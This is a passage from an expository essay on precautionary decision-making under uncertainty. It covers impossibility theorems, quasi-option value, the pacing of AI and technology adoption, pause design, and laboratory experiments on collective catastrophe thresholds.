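Both options carry a 3% chance of catastrophe, so the rule allows either, but X is obviously better. Under Peterson's more general *covariance* requirement, people should choose an option if it differs from another only in making a worse outcome less likely and a better outcome more likely. Because the rule also allows the other option, it is incompatible with this requirement.

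A defender should drop the part of the rule about equal chances, as Stewart acknowledges some might. The rule would still need more repair, because it would favour a 3% chance of a billion deaths over a 3.1% chance of a million deaths. A precautionary principle therefore has to distinguish between catastrophes, which is awkward for anyone who treats all ruin as equally and infinitely bad.

Peterson's other theorem uses a more careful rule. People should reject the option that is more likely to cause a catastrophe if the catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. He showed that this rule is inconsistent with three other conditions taken together:

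- *Dominance*: if one option turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, people do not prefer the other.
- *Total order*: people can rank all the options, and the ranking is consistent, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *The Archimedean condition*: a change in the likelihood of ordinary outcomes can make up for some change in the likelihood of a catastrophe.

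*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) illustrates the Archimedean condition with a gamble that has a 25% chance each of yielding +10, +5, −5 and −10. Lowering the chance of +10 to 15% and raising the chance of +5 to 35% makes the gamble worse. Lowering the chance of −10 to 15% and raising the chance of −5 to 35% exactly offsets that loss.

He thinks defenders of precaution should reject this condition, because the principle's central idea is that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to offset. Peterson's theorem would then assume what they deny. Steel objects that when people have only rough judgements of likelihood, nobody can say which change would exactly balance another.

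Stewart's version partly answers both objections. He proves that the careful rule leads to a contradiction even without assuming dominance, a complete ranking or exact balancing. It is enough that, in at least one case, people may accept an option that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe. Defenders therefore cannot save the rule by dropping dominance or the complete ranking. They have to give up either the Archimedean condition or the rule itself.

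Suppose a research programme would raise the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, which counts as a large enough difference, but would also make a cure for most diseases far more likely. Anyone who would accept the programme if the cure were good enough has accepted the Archimedean condition and must make an exception to the rule. A strict defender of the rule must refuse the programme however many people the cure would save. The theorem doesn't show that refusing is irrational, but most people will probably find it easier to weaken the rule so that it applies only when following it means giving up little, which is close to Gardiner's condition about gains.

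Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes, but that the principle matters most when no such list exists. For instance, nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer among the possible effects of chlorofluorocarbons. Stewart replies that the principle has no interesting use unless people can specify some outcomes, even vaguely. He seems right about decision rules, because officials cannot compare two options by their chance of a harm that nobody has imagined, though they might still have good reasons to monitor a new chemical.

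Another approach is to use trade-offs and precaution in turn. Stewart discusses a rule, associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, for cases where experts can give only a range of probabilities. Officials first keep only the options that have the highest expected value at some probability in the range. Among those, they choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose an activity is worth 10 if it goes well and −100 if it causes a catastrophe, while strict limits would make it worth 3 for certain. If the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 10%, the expected value without limits runs from 8.9 down to −1. Either option could be best, so officials compare their lowest expected values and impose the limits, because 3 is higher than −1. If the range is 1% to 5%, the expected value without limits is at least 4.5, so officials reject the limits at the first step.

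Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse Levi's order, so that officials first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected utility. They would impose the limits in both cases. Levi's order is easier to defend to an economist, since it never requires anyone to choose an option that is worse than another at every probability the experts consider possible.

### Proportionality and risk-risk trade-offs

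Steel answers the paralysis objection by requiring a precaution to be proportional to the threat, which involves two tests. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means preferring the least costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

Antibiotics, which Sandin discussed, involve a *risk-risk trade-off*, in which a measure against one danger creates or worsens another. Suppose a hospital must change any practice for which there is some scientific evidence of many future deaths. Surgery without antibiotics leads to fatal infections, so the hospital considers giving every surgical patient a week of antibiotics. But heavy use breeds resistant bacteria, which could also kill many people. The week-long course therefore fails the consistency test, because the rule that supports it also counts against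 it.

The hospital then looks for a milder measure. A single dose before the operations with the highest risk of infection might pass, if the evidence suggests that so little use barely adds to resistance. Better sterilisation of instruments might pass too. If both would prevent the same number of infections, the hospital should choose the cheaper one. Steel adds that nobody should use such comparisons as an excuse to delay action until the science is settled.

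The hospital has to apply the tests to its general policy, not to each patient separately. One extra prescription makes almost no difference to resistance, so a doctor who considers only the current patient will nearly always prescribe. Hansson warned that local caution can add up to global incaution. Resistant bacteria are a clear example, because thousands of doctors who each prescribe out of caution can together create a threat to everyone.

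Steel's tests are less decisive when every option is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a climate catastrophe that cutting emissions alone can no longer prevent, and that reflecting sunlight to cool the planet would remove this danger but carry a 1% chance of a different catastrophe. A rule against any option with more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would forbid both reflecting sunlight and doing nothing. A 5% limit would forbid doing nothing but allow reflecting sunlight. Steel lets people adjust the rule to the case and tells them to avoid versions that leave them paralysed, which favours the 5% limit. But officials can tell that this limit separates the two dangers only if they already know roughly how likely each one is. They need much less information than a full cost-benefit analysis would require, but more than maximin would.

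## Irreversibility, learning and the choice of remedy

Maximin, minimax regret and Steel's tests all treat a decision as made once, with what officials know at the time. Often officials can postpone part of the decision and learn more first. Waiting is most valuable when one option is irreversible, and economists have worked out how to calculate its value.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a company has engineered a bacterium that digests plastic waste in the sea. If the bacterium is safe, it will be worth $10 billion in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it will poison plankton around the world at a net loss of $100 billion, and nobody will be able to recall it. Biologists put the chance of harm at 10%.

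In billions of dollars, releasing the bacterium now has an expected value of

0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

A permanent ban is worth 0, so officials who consider only these two options will allow the release.

Now suppose that researchers could find out during the first period whether the bacterium is harmful. If officials wait, they lose that period's benefits. There is a 90% chance that they then learn it is safe and release it for the second period, and a 10% chance that they learn it is harmful and never release it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, which is more than releasing now is worth.

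Waiting is worth 9 only because officials expect to learn from it. If they waited and learned nothing, a release in the second period would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, so they would abandon the project and end up with 0. Economists call this difference of 9 the *quasi-option value*. Officials can subtract it from the value of releasing now, because the release brings in 8 but gives up an option worth 9.

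Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced quasi-option value in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells Arrow and Fisher's example, in which the authorities must either preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to loggers. If they don't yet know what the forest is worth, they should be willing to pay something to wait and find out. The word "quasi" distinguishes this value from an older kind of option value that depends on people disliking risk. The officials in the bacterium example should wait even though they don't dislike risk.

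Fisher later listed three conditions for quasi-option value to exist. People must be uncertain about future costs and benefits, they must have some prospect of reducing that uncertainty with time, and at least one option must be irreversible. A government that already knows a dam will wipe out a species, and knows how much people care about the species, learns nothing by waiting. Waiting therefore has no quasi-option value, though the government may have excellent other reasons not to build the dam.

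In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein turned the idea into an *Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle*. Under it, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein describes this as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in. For the bacterium, the premium is the first period's benefits. Sunstein finds the same thinking in the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve.

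In a narrow sense, everything is irreversible. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and losing a wisdom tooth is permanent. Sunstein therefore requires the harm to be serious as well. He also thinks that environmentalists often use "irreversible" to mean that a species or a wild place is unique and that no sum of money is equivalent to it. Quasi-option value measures only the flexibility that people lose when the species or place is lost.

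### When the study may fail

Researchers can seldom guarantee an answer, so suppose they have only a probability *q* of settling whether the bacterium is safe. If they fail, officials abandon the project, because releasing the bacterium for a single period is worth −1. Waiting is then worth 9*q*, which is more than 8 only if *q* is above 8/9, or about 89%, and few research programmes are that reliable.

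The result depends partly on the assumption that the benefits last for only two periods. If they last for 20, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10, or 170, and officials would go ahead even after an inconclusive study. The pause then costs them one period's expected benefit, which is 9. In return they get a probability *q* of avoiding an expected loss of 10, so *q* has to be above 90%. More generally, let *p* be the chance of harm, *L* the loss and *b* the benefit per period. If officials would otherwise release the technology, a pause of one period is worthwhile when

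*qpL* > (1 − *p*)*b*.

Asymmetric threats make this condition much easier to meet. Suppose the chance of harm is only 1%, but the loss would be $10 trillion. Over 20 periods, releasing the bacterium now still has a positive expected value of 0.99 × 200 − 0.01 × 10,000, or $98 billion. But delaying by one period costs $9.9 billion in expected benefits, while a successful study avoids an expected loss of $100 billion. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the researchers have at least a 10% chance of success. The larger the possible loss is compared with one period's benefits, the smaller the chance of success needed to justify a pause.

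This is a better argument for pausing than Taleb and colleagues' claim that ruin is infinitely bad, because it still works when the loss is finite. But it needs a rough probability. If the true chance of harm is 0.01% instead of 1%, the expected loss is only 1, and even a study that is certain to succeed costs more than it saves.

When the expected loss is large enough, releasing the technology without further study is not worthwhile. Officials then give up nothing by waiting, so even research with a poor chance of success may be worth funding. In that case, the research mainly protects the public from an unnecessary ban on a safe technology.

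### Irreversible restraint

Restraint can also have permanent consequences. Posner used option value to argue for early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, reasoning that modest cuts now make it cheaper to stop warming later. Sunstein agrees that early cuts keep one option open, but he points out that they close another, because an electricity company that scraps a coal-fired power station can't get its money back if the climate proves less sensitive than scientists feared. Building a nuclear plant instead may create other irreversible dangers. Fisher concluded that governments can't decide from the theory alone whether to invest in cutting emissions sooner or later. Sunstein thinks the likely losses from climate change do justify the investment, but that is a judgement about the size of the losses on each side. The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage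 it prevents.

A pause can also destroy the technology it is meant to test. Suppose there is a probability *r* that the company behind the bacterium goes bankrupt during the pause and its knowledge is lost. Even with a perfect study, waiting in the two-period example is then worth only 9(1 − *r*), which is less than 8 when *r* is more than 1/9. If the product is a medicine, some people who would have taken it in the first period will die. Their deaths count as a harm of waiting, and later approval cannot reverse them.

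Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher also tacitly assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the forest. Fisher and Hanemann call this "independent learning". Officials can't rely on it when the evidence comes mainly from using the technology.

### Does better science justify more prevention now?

The choice about the bacterium is all-or-nothing, but people can usually do more or less of a dangerous activity, and the damage often builds up over time. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for many years, and the danger from asbestos seems to depend on how long somebody breathes it. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether people should cut back more on such an activity now because they expect to know more about it later.

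They compared two societies that face the same risk. In one of them, scientists will report new findings before the second period. In both, people consume an amount *c*<sub>1</sub> of a possibly toxic product now and *c*<sub>2</sub> later. A fraction *k* of the first amount is still around in the second period, when welfare is

*v*(*c*<sub>2</sub> − *x*(*kc*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>)),

where *x* is the unknown harm per unit and *v* is a utility function.

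Expecting better information has two opposing effects on consumption today. People know that they will be able to use the product freely if it proves mild and sparingly if it proves toxic. This makes them better off on average, so they worry less about the future and consume more now. But their future consumption also becomes more variable, because it will depend on what they learn. Economists call people *prudent* if they save more when their future becomes riskier, and prudent people respond to the extra variability by consuming less now.

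Gollier and colleagues showed that the cautious effect dominates only if prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, is more than twice risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′. With the utility function commonly used to value catastrophes, *A* is *η*/*C* and *P* is (*η* + 1)/*C*, so the condition holds only when *η* is below 1. Published estimates of *η* range from 0.1 to 100.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that a higher *η* made people willing to pay far more to avoid a disaster, because Gollier and colleagues isolate the change in prevention that comes from expecting to learn. A society with an *η* of 3 might restrict a toxic product severely, but would restrict it a little less if it expected good science soon.

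They then added irreversibility by assuming that people can't remove the product from the environment faster than it decays. In their numerical example, each unit consumed does either 0.8 or 1.15 in damage, with equal probability. The most informative study they consider shifts the odds to 70:30.

- When *η* is 0.5, the prospect of this study reduces consumption today from 10 to 4. With irreversibility, it falls below 2.
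- When *η* is 1, the prospect of learning makes no difference by itself. With irreversibility, people consume less if the study is informative enough.
- When *η* is 2, the prospect of learning raises consumption today. With irreversibility, consumption falls over some ranges of study quality and rises over others.

Gollier and colleagues describe the conditions that support early prevention as "quite restrictive but plausible". They show that for utility functions outside one mathematical family, which includes the common formula, expecting to learn can either increase or decrease prevention, depending on the details of the risk. So to defend a precaution, officials have to explain what they will do differently once the science is more complete, and what they will no longer be able to do if they wait. Saying that the science is unfinished and the damage lasts isn't enough. The model is less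 useful for sudden ruin, because it covers damage that grows in proportion to use.

### Adopting a technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to technologies that can spread through a whole economy, such as generative AI. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. In a disaster, sectors that have switched suffer damage, and some can't switch back. For example, schools may be unable to get rid of AI chatbots once students are used to them, even if the chatbots harm learning.

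People become more optimistic as time passes without a disaster. If they start with a probability *μ*<sub>0</sub> that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster would arrive at a rate *λ*, then the probability after *t* quiet years is

*μ*(*t*) = *μ*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*λt*</sup> / (*μ*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*λt*</sup> + 1 − *μ*<sub>0</sub>).

A sector should switch when the output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. Sectors where a disaster would do less damage should therefore switch first.

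In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that have switched would be stuck, with damage of one to five times what they produce. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Their formula gives these results:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | The same at 3.8% a year |
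|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | All | All |

After the early years, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the possible loss grows along with the benefits. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger share of the total benefit, so a few years' delay matters less. This result holds only when the damage is larger than what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, a faster-improving technology should spread more quickly.

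The second reason also depends on an assumption that favours waiting. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate even if nobody uses it. Real companies pay for much of their research out of sales, so a long delay could slow the improvement and do more harm than it does in the model. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. They find this reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, but they accept that people could learn more from early use, or that early use could create more risk.

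Private firms would adopt such a technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, with one of the most dangerous sectors among the first to switch. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that badly damages democracy. A single tax on use would slow adoption in every sector without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a regulatory sandbox, which bans the technology until a set date in the sectors where it could do the most damage and lets the others choose freely. Regulators would need to know roughly which uses are dangerous, but not exactly how dangerous.

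### Learning through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans challenges the assumption that time alone brings knowledge. He distinguishes "lab learning", which happens without adoption, from learning by doing, which requires it. He was responding partly to Acemoglu and Lensman and partly to a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their most advanced work.

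Suppose a technology brings benefits of $10 billion per period but has a 35% chance of also doing $30 billion of damage per period. On average it loses $0.5 billion per period, so nobody should adopt it if they can't learn anything more. Now suppose that using it everywhere for one period would reveal whether it does the damage, and that people could then stop. They would lose $0.5 billion on average in the first period, followed by a 65% chance of gaining $10 billion in the second. The expected total is a gain of $6 billion, so the chance to learn through use makes the technology worth adopting.

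If people can't stop, they also face a 35% chance of losing a net $20 billion in the second period, and the total falls to −$1 billion. They might do better with a smaller release. Suppose they adopt the technology at half the scale, with half the damage and half the chance of noticing it:

- The first period costs $0.25 billion on average.
- There is a 17.5% chance that they see harm and are stuck with a loss of $10 billion, which subtracts $1.75 billion on average.
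- There is an 82.5% chance that they see no harm and adopt the technology fully, which adds $3 billion on average after allowing for harm they missed.

Even when a technology is irreversible, people who are somewhat pessimistic about it can have a reason to try it on a limited scale. Gans finds that the prospect of learning makes optimists, by contrast, hold back some of what they would otherwise have adopted at once.

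If a laboratory detects any harm with probability *d*, waiting for its report is worth 7*d* − 0.5 in this example. Waiting is better than the reversible trial only if *d* is above 93%, but it is better than the irreversible half-scale release if *d* is above about 21%. So even a fairly poor laboratory can be worth waiting for when people can't undo a release.

The kind of learning available depends on the hazard. Gans thinks tests before release work well for medicines, buildings and other physical products, because they behave in use much as they do in the test. Tests are less informative when the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and then change how a whole population behaves. Trials can also overstate harm. A trial in schools might find that AI makes students lazy, but miss the better ways of teaching that would develop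 over several years.

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about facts. Faster adoption makes sense if people can stop using a technology and can learn about it only by using it, but they should go slowly if they can't stop and can learn without using it. Gans deals mainly with familiar harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and assumes damage is proportional to the scale of use. The bacterium doesn't fit that assumption because it multiplies, so releasing half as much might do the same damage a week later. Nor can anybody learn from a trial that ends in ruin. His argument is much weaker for such threats, but anyone who proposes a pause should still answer his question of how researchers will learn during it.

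### Banning what nobody can test

Randall distinguishes novel interventions, such as a new organism, from business-as-usual stresses, such as fishing or burning coal. Combined with the economics of learning, this distinction gives a rough guide to which remedy fits which threat. Randall also wants a remedy to both protect people and produce evidence about the threat.

*Prohibition* fits a first release that nobody could recall or safely test. Suppose no tank can reproduce the ocean and a few escaped cells would be enough to colonise it. Laboratory work is then very unlikely to settle the question, and a field trial amounts to a full release. Waiting has little quasi-option value, so officials have to choose between releasing the bacterium and banning it. If credible evidence points to a possible catastrophic loss, a ban is better unless the benefits are also enormous.

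Unnecessary bans tend to be harder to detect than missed warnings, which eventually lead to visible damage. If officials banned ten unrelated technologies that each had a 10% chance of being harmful, about nine of the bans would be unnecessary. But nobody would see the benefits they had lost, and companies would have little reason to study products they could not sell, so the mistakes might never be discovered.

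Officials can reduce this problem by banning only the release, keeping contained research legal and setting a date to review the evidence. This may not be possible for the most dangerous technologies. If the research itself could cause an accidental release, the ban has to cover the research too, and officials will then get almost no new evidence. A ban on research is therefore the hardest to justify on Randall's terms, and officials should keep it for cases where an escape would be catastrophic and containment is unreliable.

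Like emissions cuts, a ban has to bind everyone who could cause the harm. Otherwise, a country that forbids the bacterium loses the benefits and still shares the damage.

### Mitigating what has already begun

People can't undo their past use of coal or antibiotics, and they often depend on these things too much to stop at once. A government that halted all fossil fuel use tomorrow would leave hospitals without power, but one that changed nothing until scientists had finished their work would let the damage build up. *Mitigation* suits such cases because officials can reduce the stress these activities cause in steps, see what happens and adjust.

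People learn more from some ways of mitigating a threat than from others. Suppose a fish stock is falling and nobody knows whether fishing or warmer water is to blame. The authorities could cut every boat's catch by a third, or they could close a third of the fishing grounds, which might protect a similar number of fish. If the fish then recover only in the closed areas, fishing was probably the cause. If they keep declining everywhere at the same rate, the authorities should look for another cause. The closure meets Randall's demand for protection and evidence better than the general cut does, although fish that swim between the areas would blur the result.

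Officials can also prepare for harm before they know whether it will happen. Gans suggests investing in cybersecurity, in support for people who lose their jobs, and in trusted records that nobody can alter. He also wants governments to fund several designs of a new technology, even if one dominates the market. He cites nuclear power, where early choices reflected military needs more than safety or efficiency, and later developers found it hard to change direction. If a design turns out to be dangerous, people can abandon it more easily when another is ready.

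Mitigation may achieve very little, however, when a system has a tipping point. If a fish stock collapses whenever boats take more than 100 tons a year, cutting the catch from 150 tons to 120 costs the fishermen income and may only delay the collapse. Such a cut can be worse than either no cut or a sufficient one. Monitoring helps if signs of strain appear early enough to act on, but some systems give no clear warning. When ruin is possible and the tipping point is unknown, officials need to set the limit well below their best estimate of it, and if the margin is large enough, the limit is effectively a ban.

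In Gans's model, when adoption is reversible and people can learn about harm only through use, mitigation that reduces the possible damage also reduces the value of finding out about it. Spending less on learning is sensible if the protection works, but a government could rely on protection that hasn't been tested in a real emergency and spend too little on finding out whether the danger is real.

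### What a pause needs

*Pause, study and reassess* makes most sense for a new activity that researchers can contain while they study it. If sealed tanks of seawater can show what the bacterium does to plankton, a pause both protects the ocean and produces evidence, so Randall would accept weaker evidence of a threat as grounds for a pause. The pause has to begin before the release, because only mitigation is possible once the bacterium is in the sea.

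A pause has four parts:

- A *trigger* decides when it starts. For the bacterium, this might be a repeated laboratory finding that it kills some species of plankton. If any rumour is enough, rivals can stop each other's work at will. If the trigger requires proof of damage at sea, the pause will start too late.
- A *research question* has to have an answer that could change the decision. Researchers could find out whether the bacterium kills the 20 most common kinds of plankton, but they can't prove that it will never do any harm. If officials would ban or release it whatever the result, they gain nothing by waiting.
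- A *deadline or resumption test* stops the pause from becoming a ban that nobody has openly defended. Officials can apply the condition *qpL* > (1 − *p*)*b* again at the end of each period. As researchers finish the easier experiments, their chance of settling the question in the next period usually falls, and eventually another period costs more than it is likely to save.
- *Someone to decide* must have the authority to resume, restrict or ban the activity, and that authority has to cover everybody who could carry it out. Otherwise the researchers may finish their work and find that nobody is able to act on it.

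The resumption test needs particular care because a finding of no harm is only as reassuring as the study was thorough. Suppose the chance of harm is 10% and the study would detect a real harm half of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of harm falls only to about 5.3%. With a study that would detect a real harm 95% of the time, it falls to about 0.6%. A rule that lets the company go ahead unless somebody finds harm by a certain date would treat both studies the same and give the company a reason to prefer the weaker one. A better rule would specify in advance what the study must be able to detect.

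Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy for AI with a similar structure. The regulator either releases an algorithm immediately or tests it in a sandbox (here a limited trial) and uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax equal to the expected harm, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, everyone shares the same beliefs, and a separate tax for each sector can produce the best result. Disagreement about the danger is common with new technologies, so testing before deciding on release seems more practical.

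Critics of pauses fairly object that a pause may end without anyone having learned what matters. In the original two-period example, a study with an 80% chance of success makes waiting worth only 7.2, less than the 8 from releasing the bacterium immediately. A pause may also cut off the sales that would have paid for the research, and a competitor in another country may use the time to catch up. The objection is strongest for harms that depend on how millions of people will behave, since no laboratory can reproduce them. It is weaker for a physical or biological threat that researchers can study in confinement, especially when the possible loss is hundreds of times larger than the loss from a one-period delay. Even then, a government that orders a pause should be ready to pay for the research itself.

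## Games and laboratory experiments on shared losses

For many collective threats, nobody has the authority to impose a ban or pause on everyone who could cause the harm, so each government or firm decides for itself whether to hold back. They may all want to avoid a disaster and still fail, because each alone bears the burden of its own restraint but shares the benefit with everyone else.

### How a threshold changes the game

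Suppose two countries can each spend 10 on cutting pollution, and every cut saves each of them 6 in damage. If both cut, each saves 12 and ends up 2 better off. The first two rows of the table give one country's payoff when the damage is gradual. In the last two rows, a disaster also costs each country 20 unless both cut.

| | The other country cuts | The other country doesn't cut |
|---|---|---|
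| **Gradual damage: cut** | 2 | −4 |
| **Gradual damage: don't cut** | 6 | 0 |
| **Disaster unless both cut: cut** | 2 | −24 |
| **Disaster unless both cut: don't cut** | −14 | −20 |

When the damage is gradual, a country does better by not cutting, whatever the other does. Both countries can work this out, so neither cuts, and each gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get if both cut. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

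With a known threshold for disaster, a country that expects the other to cut emissions should cut too, because a payoff of 2 is better than −14. This is a *coordination game* with two stable outcomes, or *Nash equilibria*, in which neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. In one, both countries cut, and in the other, neither does. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* applies the idea to large emitters such as China and the United States, each of which would have a selfish reason to reduce emissions if it were confident that enough others would do the same.

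The threshold helps only if a country's own cut greatly lowers the chance of disaster. A cut costs the country 10 and saves it 6 in gradual damage, so to be worthwhile it must also lower the chance of losing 20 by more than 20 percentage points. If nobody knows how much restraint is enough, one country's cut may not lower the chance by that much, and the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

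### Six players and a target

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether groups could reach a known target with real money at stake. They put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate fund. Each group needed €120 by the end, or an average of €20 per player. If it fell short, its members risked losing all the money they had kept.

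The researchers set the probability of that loss at 90%, 50% or 10%, with ten groups playing at each level. Five groups reached the target when the probability was 90%, one when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

The failures when the probability of loss was 10% are easy to justify, because a player who gives a fair share to a successful group keeps €20, while each player expects to keep €36 if nobody gives anything. That expected amount falls to €20 when the probability of loss is 50% and to €4 when it is 90%. Reaching the target was clearly better for everyone only at 90%, and half of the groups still failed there. Most of the failed groups came close, so their members contributed most of the money needed and then usually lost what they had left.

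### Doubt about where the danger begins

Scott Barrett developed the theory of catastrophic thresholds in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, and he and Astrid Dannenberg tested it in the laboratory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They found that groups cooperated about as well when they were unsure how large the loss would be as when they knew, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

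The difference makes sense from a single player's point of view. Someone who might lose anything from €10 to €20 would still lose €15 on average, and so has the same reason as before to help the group reach the target. But if the target itself is uncertain, no player can tell whether one more contribution will be enough to reach it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how the degree of uncertainty about a tipping point affects cooperation. They assigned 500 students to groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five treatments. Each player could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold averaged 150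 chips in all treatments, but the range of possible values differed. Players first made a nonbinding announcement of how many chips they intended to buy, then decided once how many to buy.

An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, each chip bought within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to a buyer who stands to lose €15. If the range is 20 chips, each lowers the chance by only 5 points, worth €0.75. The break-even range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Players who expect the others to contribute enough should contribute too if the range is narrower than this, and leave it to the others if it is wider.

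| Threshold | What one more chip is worth to its buyer in avoided loss | Groups that bought enough to rule out disaster | Players who bought as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

The results fit the theory closely. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not rule out disaster still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed. Players still bought more chips than self-interest alone would justify, mostly cheap ones.

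Groups would have earned more by cooperating in every treatment. With the widest range, each member would have ended up €14 better off if the group had bought all 200 chips than if it had bought none. A single decision-maker in charge of all ten accounts would therefore have bought every chip. Taleb and colleagues argue that doubt about a global danger should make people more careful. This is good advice for a single decision-maker, but the same doubt can make each player in a group less careful.

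The dividing line of 15.8 chips depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €30, the line would be at 31.6 chips, and groups facing a range of 140 to 160 or 135 to 165 should in theory be able to cooperate. Groups could therefore cooperate despite wide uncertainty if the catastrophe were vastly larger than the cost of restraint, although nobody can run the experiment with losses that large. Some dangers also have no sharp threshold. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, analysed risks that fall in many different ways as people contribute more, and found that the way the risk falls strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

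If the threshold can't deter free riders, countries can try to do so themselves. In the two-country example with gradual damage, suppose a country that cuts also restricts trade with one that doesn't, which lowers the free rider's payoff by 5. Free riding on the other country's cut is then worth 1 instead of 6, less than the 2 from cutting. This makes it a coordination game again, without the countries needing to know any threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

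### Warnings along the way

Groups in the poker-chip game decided only once, whereas governments can adjust as scientists learn more. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore returned to ten rounds and groups of six in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 participants in Australia. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of what was left if the group missed the threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and two-thirds of these groups received an unexpected warning after round 5 that narrowed the range.

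| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It also seems to have lowered the chance of disaster from 61% to 42%, but with ten groups in each treatment, that difference could be due to luck. The vaguer warning had no detectable effect on contributions or the chance of disaster.

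When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, groups that never received a warning contributed $101 on average. This was close to the $107 that would have maximised a group's expected earnings, even with a 56% chance of disaster. The results from these groups are therefore less clear evidence than they appear for Hurlstone and colleagues' conclusion that uncertainty undermined cooperation.

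The groups that received the precise warning made a more obvious mistake. If each player had given $22 in total, the group would have reached $132 and everyone would have kept $18 for certain. At $20 each, they faced a 50% chance of disaster and would keep $11 on average. Only two of the ten groups reached $132. Hurlstone and colleagues describe this as a failure to follow the precautionary principle, but ordinary expected-value reasoning would have been enough to justify giving the extra $2.

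Small disasters might make a better warning than a scientific announcement. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti tested this with 540 students in Nottingham, using the original game with a 90% probability of loss. In one treatment, everyone lost £1 each time the group was behind schedule after round 2, 4, 6 or 8. In another, the four losses rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16. Groups could avoid these losses at no extra cost, since they needed the same money for the final target. Even so, 21 of 30 groups facing the constant losses and 18 of 30 facing the rising ones fell behind at least once. About the same share of groups reached the final target as in a control treatment without interim losses.

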